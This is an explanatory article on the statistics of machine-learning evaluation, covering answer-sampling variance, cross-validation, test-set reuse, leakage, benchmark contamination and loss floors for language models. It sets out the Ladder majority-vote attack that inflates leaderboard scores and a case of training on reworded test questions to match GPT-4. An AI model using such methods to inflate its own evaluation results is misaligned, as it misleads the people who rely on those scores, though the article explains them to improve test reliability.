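Here x is the model's chance of getting a question right, σ² is the variance of a single answer's score around that chance, n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers sampled per question. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Compared with sampling one answer per question, sampling two reduces the estimate's variance by a third and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

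A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so E(σ²) becomes zero. On true-or-false questions in this example, however, Var(x) triples to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one random answer per question, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers helps a great deal. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

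| Comparison | Smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Some evaluators run the test several times and report the spread of the scores as the margin of error. Wang objects that this ignores the choice of questions. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeated runs would show no variation, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking. The spread between runs is the right measure only if those particular questions are all that matters, as with a list of famous open problems.

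Questions also often come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. A *clustered* standard error accounts for this by including the product of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same group. For an Anthropic model on DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

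Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, even with a paired comparison and no noise from sampling answers. Wang notes that leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that one well-known test has fewer than 100.

Adding more questions doesn't reduce errors from the grading. Many evaluations use another language model as the judge, and its verdicts depend on the choice of model and how the evaluator words the instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in two applications the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that account for these choices. The usual 95% intervals also became less reliable as the data grew. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains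 that adding questions removes the noise from sampling questions but not the judge's error, so the interval narrows around a score that the judge has shifted.

### One network or a training recipe

Error on a test set estimates how well one trained network performs. Researchers who propose a new architecture or optimizer usually make a broader claim, that their training recipe would also work well with other training data and other random starting weights. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, argue that people often confuse the performance of a network with that of the recipe that produced it. A recipe's average error is the expected error of the networks it produces, over random training sets of a given size and random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices). Ranking two recipes means comparing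 these averages rather than one network from each.

Luo and Barber prove that a recipe's average error is much harder to establish. Suppose an analyst has N labelled examples and wants to show that a recipe's average error is below τ with training sets of size n. The analyst can run the recipe as often as they like but makes no assumptions about how it works or where the data come from. If the test may wrongly approve a bad recipe with probability at most α, its chance of approving a good one with average error R is at most about

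α × [1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ)]^(N/n)

when the worst possible predictor is wrong on every example. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, even a perfect recipe has only about a 6% chance of approval if N is barely larger than n. Getting that chance up to 80% takes enough data for about 26 separate training sets. Cross-validation, resampling and simulated data can't get around the limit. The difficulty is that a recipe might produce an excellent network most of the time and a useless one now and then, and a few runs may not include a failure.

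This is a worst case, and most researchers assume that their recipes are better behaved. A natural assumption is that a recipe is *stable*, meaning that removing one training example changes its predictions little. Luo and Barber show that this assumption helps only when it is so strong that all the resulting networks have nearly the same error, in which case testing one of them is enough anyway.

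### What cross-validation estimates

*K-fold cross-validation* uses every example for both training and testing:

1. Divide the data at random into K equal parts, or folds. K is often 5 or 10.
2. Train on all the folds but one, and record the errors on the fold left out.
3. Repeat until each fold has been left out once, then average all the errors.

Practitioners then usually train a final model on all the data and quote the cross-validation error as its error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that the cross-validation error does not quite estimate the final model's error. For least-squares regression with a correct model and Gaussian noise, they prove that the cross-validation error is statistically independent of the final model's true error, given the inputs. This is because the cross-validation error depends only on the residuals, which in this setting are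 independent of the fitted coefficients that determine the true error. Cross-validation on a different data set with the same inputs and fresh outcomes would therefore be equally informative about the final model.

Cross-validation estimates a training procedure's average error over many training sets better than it estimates the final model's error. The proof of this covers only least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, the cross-validation error followed the final model's error only weakly, and some regularized models behaved similarly. The distinction matters little when the data are plentiful compared with the number of coefficients, because the final model's error is then close to the average.

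The usual confidence intervals are a more practical problem. Analysts often take the standard deviation of the n errors and divide by √n, as for a test set. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 inputs, of which four mattered, and found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. With m examples per fold, the variance of the average error is

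a₁/n + a₂(m − 1)/n + a₃(n − m)/n

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual interval keeps only the first term. But errors in the same fold come from the same trained model, and errors in different folds come from models that share most of their training data, so the covariances are usually positive. In the simulation, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate, and the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

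A single round of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of this variance. Bates and colleagues propose *nested cross-validation*, which repeatedly sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the rest and checks the result against that fold. Its intervals were much closer to the intended reliability, but it needs about 1,000 times as many model fits. In their simulated example, this takes ten seconds on a personal computer.

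Training a large network even ten times usually takes too much compute, so deep learning relies on fixed training, validation and test sets. With a fixed split, the test errors are independent once training is over, so the simple interval is valid for the network trained on that split. But some data are never used for training, and a small test set gives a wide interval.

### Variation between seeds and splits

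Researchers often retrain with several random seeds to show that a result isn't a fluke. Bouthillier and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using five tasks that covered images, text and the binding of protein fragments to an immune molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 training runs for each. Redrawing the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the training examples or repeating the search for settings such as the step size each had about the same effect as changing the weights. The total variation was comparable to typical published improvements.

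They then simulated how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion by training each method once and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement. Researchers using this approach would miss about 75% of meaningful improvements and pick a winner about 10% of the time when there was no difference. They recommend varying as much as is practical at once, including the data split, and counting how often one method beats the other. In the simulation, this missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

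Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, asked how much repeated splitting helps. Of the most popular fifth of data sets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. If a fifth of 1,000 examples are held out for testing, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points.

They repeatedly split a small *study set* at random, usually into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the test scores. To find out how wrong the averages were, they took the study sets from much larger data sets and used a large share of the remaining examples to measure each trained model's true error almost exactly. They report the result as a *sample gain*, the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give equally small estimation errors.

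On simulated data with 1,000 training examples, the sample gain after 200 splits was about 5 for ridge regression and for a method that averages decision trees. It was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on random features. For image networks trained to detect cancer in tissue scans and language models trained to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. When each split tests a fifth of the data, a common rule is to stop after five, since that is enough to test every example once. The gain was still rising at that point in all of these settings.

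An approximation they derive explains why the gains differ:

sample gain ≈ K/[1 + (K − 1)ω]

K is the number of splits. The *redundancy* ω is the share of the data used for testing, times the correlation between two trained models' losses on examples that both left out. If a fifth of the data is used for testing and the models always make the same mistakes, the correlation is 1 and ω is 0.2. The gain can't exceed 5 in that case, because the whole study set is five times as large as one test set. Retrained neural networks make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in the average. Three splits are enough for a rough estimate of ω, which makes it a useful guide to when to stop adding splits. Across 663 simulated settings, the rank correlation between ω and the gain was −0.81.

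Retraining on one fixed split can't achieve the same. It averages out the mistakes that vary with the seed, but the test examples stay the same, and if they are unusually hard, every run will score too low. However, the sample gain covers only the noise from testing, not the differences in true error between the trained models, so a gain of 10 can overstate how precisely the recipe's average error is known.

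The Yelp experiments also show that a ranking of recipes can depend on what "better" means. With 3,000 training reviews, the language model BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa. But XLM-RoBERTa won about 70–85% of the comparisons on a single split. It was usually a little better but occasionally failed to learn, which lowered its average. With a single split, BERT came first in 24% of runs, and a larger test set lowered that to 18% or less. With 20 splits, which were more likely to include some of the failures, BERT came first in 56% of runs, which is still far from reliable. Someone who needs only one network and can discard a failed run might reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa.

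## How reuse, leakage and contamination spoil a test set

Held-out testing depends on the test examples playing no part in building the model, but in practice they often do. *Reuse* means that researchers use test scores to decide what to build next. *Leakage* is a flaw in collecting or preparing the data that makes the test examples easier to predict than new cases would be. *Contamination* means that the test questions, often with their answers, are in the training data, usually because someone posted them on the web. It is a form of leakage, but in language models it is much harder to find and prevent.

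### Raising a test score without learning anything

When people choose models by their scores on one test set, the models can come to suit those particular examples, which is called *adaptive overfitting*. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that deliberately overfits in this way. Suppose a competition host has 10,000 examples with secret labels, each 0 or 1, and reports the accuracy of any list of labels an entrant submits.

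1. Submit k lists of random labels and note their scores.
2. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each example, take the label that most of the remaining lists gave it, and submit the result.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lists that survive step 2 average about 50.4%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any example, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The vote scores about 57% with 1,000 random lists and about 71% with 10,000. The attacker never looked at the inputs, so they can only guess the labels of new examples.

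Testing many models does much less damage if someone fixes them all in advance. As in the derivation of the compression bound, each model's small chance of a misleading score adds to the total, so the largest error among k models grows only like √(log k/n), where n is the number of test examples. The argument fails once the choice of a model depends on earlier scores. The error can then grow like √(k/n), as it does in the attack. For n = 10,000, in percentage points:

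| Models tested (k) | √(log k/n) | √(k/n) | Gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 32 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 21 |

The two rates leave out constant factors, which is why the attack gains less than √(k/n). In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) consider models that are fixed in advance and each have a true accuracy of 75.6%. They calculate that the 50,000 ImageNet test images are enough to measure 257,397 such models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence for all of them at once.

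### Thresholdout

Adaptive overfitting can occur without any cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted the label by a vote among them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out data both to select the attributes and to test the classifier.

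Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can ask for the accuracy of any model, and the program answers as follows:

1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, report the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
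4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that the training accuracy is about right. Because of the noise, no single held-out example has much effect on the answers, so the analyst can't tailor a model to those examples. The analyst can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of questions that use up the budget grows more slowly than n². In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with a threshold of four percentage points. When 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

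The method has two drawbacks for deep learning. An answer can be wrong by about the threshold, which at four points is more than the gap between many competing models. An interpolating network also has a training accuracy of 100%, so every question uses up some of the budget unless the network's test accuracy is nearly perfect too. The theorem doesn't require the first estimate to come from the training data, though, so a separate validation set could supply it.

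### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

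Chance can't explain drops this large, because 10,000 new ImageNet photographs give a margin of error of at most one point. That leaves adaptive overfitting and a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that overfitting wasn't the main cause, since recent models would then have gained on the old images without gaining much on the new ones.

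Small choices in assembling a test set can greatly affect its difficulty. Recht and colleagues made three new versions of the ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in the share of paid annotators who had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher when that share averaged 93%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 11.8 points lower at 73%. They used the last version for their main results because its share was closest to the original test set's 71%.

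Even that match seems to have been imperfect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that a share based on a few annotators is noisy, and that matching on it selected photographs that were harder than they appeared. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, down from 11.7.

The evidence against severe overfitting is strong, but mild overfitting could have gone unnoticed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that an equal drop in accuracy for every model would not change the slope. Harder images can also make the slope steeper, which might hide a small amount of overfitting in the newer models.

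### Evidence from Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but scores on the private part determine the winner. Since the two parts normally differ only by chance, public scores well above the private ones suggest adaptive overfitting.

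*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, and neither was systematically higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. One data set was not split randomly, three had a public or private part of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

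The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effects were typically below one percentage point. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of these entries were about one percentage point too high. In many competitions the gaps were larger than a simple model of chance predicts, although with hundreds of thousands of test examples even a negligible gap is statistically detectable. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

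This is the best evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm, since it covers many kinds of data and models. But Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit, and entrants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to tune their models to the public one. Neither restraint applies to developers who tune a model for a public benchmark.

### Why reuse does so little harm

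One explanation is that the models people test are alike. Mania and colleagues found that two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together, so testing another one adds little risk of a misleading score. The similarity is well established, but its measured benefit is modest. If the models are fixed in advance, researchers can safely test about four times as many, and far more only under a strong assumption about how mistakes coincide. If researchers choose models based on earlier scores, the theorem requires similarity among all the models they might have tried after any sequence of scores, which is much harder to check.

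Having many classes also helps limit overfitting from reuse. A wrong answer on a two-class problem reveals the right one, but on ImageNet it leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of submissions needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They then attacked ImageNet, starting from a network with 75.1% accuracy. After 5,200 submissions, a basic attack had gained 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images about which the network was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between its two most likely classes for each of them raised it to 3.0 points. An honest researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation,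 because Kaggle's 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two classes, also showed little overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggest that paying attention only to improvements protects researchers from overfitting the test set. Their Ladder algorithm releases a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Accuracy can't rise by that margin many times, so the entrant gets little information to exploit. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the reported best score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Researchers who ignore everything except clear improvements are in effect following the same rule.

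The Ladder's protection has limits. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about a million test examples, and an entrant with unlimited accounts can get around the Ladder entirely. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works even when the attacker sees only improvements in the score. The attacker adds random features and keeps each one that makes the score jump, so the final model contains only features that match the test labels by luck. Researchers also learn from failures, for instance when they report how much accuracy a model loses without each of its parts. The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the gap between the worst case and what happens in practice.

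### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or prepared. That relationship won't exist in the cases the model is meant for, so the test score is usually too high. A larger test set makes adaptive overfitting less serious, but it doesn't correct leakage, because it only narrows the margin of error around a wrong score.

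A common mistake is to prepare the data before splitting them. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 cases with random labels and 5,000 inputs of pure noise. They pick the 100 inputs that correlate best with the labels over all 50 cases, then cross-validate a classifier that uses those inputs. The estimated error averages 3%, although the true error is 50%. Choosing the inputs again in each round of cross-validation, from the training cases alone, removes the bias. Duplicating examples of a rare class before the split causes a similar problem, because copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets.

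In medical data, the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite tried to predict gene mutations from tissue images, with different images of the same patients in both sets. A model can then score well by recognising patients, which doesn't help with new ones. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image prevents this. Inputs can also leak the answer. Another study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. When the task is to predict the future, information also leaks if some of the training data are more recent than the test data.

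Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. They found 22 reviews of errors in 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The reviews are not a random sample, so these counts don't show what share of papers have leakage. The counts are probably too low, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

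They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models were thought to be far better than logistic regression. Every paper in their review that claimed this had leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than decades-old logistic regression models.

### Contamination

Developers train language models on so much text that nobody could read it all to check for test questions. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which would take one person over 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Programs can search for exact copies of test questions, but when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, a bug in this process left some text that overlapped with test sets in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

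Exact searches also miss paraphrases and translations. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The model matched GPT-4's scores, and the usual checks for overlapping strings missed the rewordings. A looser search catches more of them but also flags harmless text, such as an encyclopedia article that a reading test happens to quote. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because most developers keep their training data secret.

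*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for contamination that doesn't require the training data. If the questions in a benchmark are in no particular order, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a random shuffle. A model that assigns the published order a clearly higher probability was almost certainly trained on the file. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss contamination from questions that were scattered across the web, so a negative result doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on them.

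None of these methods measures how much contamination raised the score. A question that appeared once among trillions of training tokens may not have affected the model's answer. A more direct approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, by writing about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error for the difference between two sets of this size is about three points, so a drop of eight points is too large to be chance, but the comparison would miss a small effect. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability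 also tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had partly memorised those problems.

Mathematics competitions supply new questions every year. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, tests models on competitions soon after they take place, and reports strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). But new questions are not always original, and several problems on the 2025 exam closely resembled ones that were already online.

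### Private, dated and renewed test sets

Keeping a test set private prevents its questions from spreading across the web. But an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key. It does not protect against reuse, because the majority-vote attack needs only the scores.

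A dated test set uses only questions published after the model's training data were collected. It works even if you don't trust the developer's filtering, so long as the date is accurate and later training has not added newer text. But such test sets are often small and soon out of date. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points at 80% accuracy. Any model trained since early 2025 may also have seen the 2025 problems.

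Renewing a test set deals with both reuse and contamination, but it requires writing new questions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes renewal as a common stage in the life of a benchmark, and notes that new versions may be deliberately harder. This makes a drop in score from the old version to the new one hard to interpret, and the ImageNet experiment shows that the problem can remain even when researchers try to keep the difficulty the same. It is safer to run all the models on the new questions and compare them with each other. A model that falls much further than others with similar old scores has probably overfitted or seen the old questions. If every model drops by a similar amount, it is more likely that the new questions are harder.

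## How close held-out loss comes to the best achievable

A clean test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's error, but the error alone doesn't show how much room there is for improvement. R² doesn't show this either, because its scale runs from 0 for predicting the mean to 1 for perfect prediction, and noise makes perfect prediction impossible. A better measure of fit would set the top of the scale at the best achievable result, which requires knowing the noise floor. For classifiers and language models, the error is usually measured as cross-entropy loss on held-out data.

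### Splitting the loss in two

Take a single input, and let p(y) be the true probability of each outcome y and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the outcome. It doesn't contain q, so no model can change it, and its average over all inputs is the noise floor. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

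Suppose half of all patients have a 90% chance of recovering, the other half have a 10% chance, and the inputs show which group each patient belongs to. The table gives the loss of four models that differ in how much probability they assign to the more likely outcome.

| Probability given to the likelier outcome | Loss | Noise floor | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
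| 0.70 | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.145 |

The entropy R² that some software reports treats zero as the best possible loss, so the perfect model in the third row scores only 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53. If the analyst knew the lowest achievable loss, they could instead report the share of the removable loss that each model removes, which is 100% for the perfect model and 68% for the one that predicts 70%.

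Test data show a model's loss but not the lowest loss achievable. A loss of 0.441 could come from a mediocre model of one group of patients or a perfect model of a less predictable group.

### Why data alone do not reveal the floor

Suppose a million different photographs are each labelled 0 or 1 by the flip of a fair coin. Nobody can predict the labels, so the floor on the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Now suppose someone flips a coin once for every possible photograph, records the results in a table, and labels the same million photographs from the table. The photograph now determines its label completely, so the floor is 0.

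As long as no photograph appears twice, the two procedures produce any given set of labels with the same probability, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however many photographs there are. Only repeats would help, because the table would always give a repeated photograph the same label, while fresh coin flips would give it two different labels half the time. This is why the repeated alloy specimens were so valuable for estimating the noise directly.

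The rule could also be simple. A short encryption program with a secret key could replace the table, and no practical analysis would distinguish its output from coin flips. The lowest possible loss would still be 0 in principle, but no one without the key could do better than 0.693.

The lowest achievable loss therefore can't be higher than the expected loss of the best model so far, but it could be anywhere below that. To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume something about the source of the data. For instance, if similar inputs are assumed to have similar outcome probabilities, near neighbours can substitute for repeated observations of the same input.

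### Several labels for each item

When people supply the labels, researchers can collect repeated labels by showing the same photograph to many annotators. If 45 of 50 say "cat" and 5 say "dog", the estimated entropy for that photograph is 0.325 nats. The average entropy across photographs estimates the lowest achievable loss for predicting what a randomly chosen annotator would say.

A few labels per item are not enough to estimate entropy accurately, because small samples make people look more unanimous than they are. Suppose people are split 50:50 on an item and two annotators label it. Their labels agree half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value.

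The method also measures disagreement between people, which isn't always the noise that limits a model's loss. Radiologists may disagree about a scan even when a biopsy would settle the question, so a model trained on biopsy results could do better than their disagreement suggests. The method hardly applies to language models, because a long passage of text usually occurs only once, with one continuation. Asking volunteers to continue it would measure how the volunteers write, not how the original author did.

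### The constant in a scaling law

Developers of language models estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train many models of different sizes and fit a *scaling law* to the held-out losses, usually of the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give the standard interpretation, which is that E accounts for the entropy of the data.

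In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind produced the best-known fit. They trained more than 400 models and estimated E at 1.69. For their largest model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, their formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is removable. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They corrected E to 1.82, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is removable.

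The two fits nearly agree on the loss, but the correction cut the estimated room for improvement by more than a third. Both floors lie well below any loss in the data, so they depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the true curve bends beyond the largest model, E is wrong, and the scaling law's good fit within the observed range can't rule that out. Even a correct E is only the limit for one kind of network trained on one kind of data, and a better design might get below it.

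### Perplexity and bits per byte

A language model's loss is an average over the tokens of a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate", where the last token's contribution depends on the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. *Perplexity* is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4.

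Natural logarithms give the loss in units called *nats*. Dividing by log 2, or 0.693, converts it to bits, and dividing again by the average length of a token gives *bits per byte*, where a byte is the space a computer uses to store one English letter. For a loss of 2.0 nats per token and 4 bytes per token,

2.0/0.693 = 2.89 bits per token, and 2.89/4 = 0.72 bits per byte

A good predictor can also compress text, because an encoding program can give short codes to tokens with high predicted probability. A byte has 8 bits, so a program using this model could shrink the text to about 9% of its original size.

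Losses per token are comparable only between models with the same *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. If another model has the same 0.72 bits per byte but uses tokens of 3 bytes, its loss per token is 1.5 and its perplexity is 4.5. These figures look much better, but the model predicts the text equally well, because it makes more predictions and each is easier. Bits per byte is not affected by this difference in token length.

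Losses on different texts cannot be converted to a common scale, because the lowest achievable loss varies from text to text. Computer code is full of brackets and repeated names that are easy to predict, so a weak model may have a lower loss on code than a strong model has on poetry. Even on a single text, a model has an advantage if its training data resembled that text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training methods and data collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. For these reasons, they compared the models on ten benchmarks rather than by loss, although this made the results noisier. They found that better data had cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold and better methods had cut it 3.7-fold.

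### Why language models rarely interpolate

Language models seldom fit their training data perfectly, partly because they train on most of it only once and partly because they lack the room to memorise it all. The Chinchilla work recommended about 20 training tokens per weight. If each token contains 1.82 nats (2.6 bits) of noise, 20 tokens contain about 52 bits that no pattern predicts. A weight stored in 16 bits can't hold that much, even if the noise were only a third as large. A model can still memorise passages that occur many times on the web, and the gap between training and held-out loss can grow when developers run out of fresh text and repeat what they have.

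### OpenAI's losses for 13 models

AI companies used to keep their models' losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. A *base model* is a language model that has gone through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text, but not the further training that turns it into an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from pretraining, and that developers should share loss as a common measure.

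The held-out text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Notes on the development of an earlier model, *GPT 4.5*, quote a team member calling the internal codebase their best held-out text because it has never been public. Using private code avoids contamination from the web but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the published charts. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732. The perplexity was 2.5 for GPT-4o and 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

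The share of the possible improvement this represents depends on the floor. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed 20% of the excess loss if the floor for this code were 0.2, and 70% if it were 0.7. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until methods of understanding and monitoring AI reach a stated milestone. Loss has two advantages for this purpose: it can be measured before later training makes a model more capable, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four difficulties he concedes: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't translate into practical tests, they don't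 reflect progress made after pretraining, and the floor is unknown.

Of these problems, comparing loss between companies is the easiest to fix. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. Measuring each company's loss on the same text, in bits per byte, would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble the text.

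### A sevenfold faster fall

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the evaluation group METR fitted two joined straight lines to the published losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times faster.

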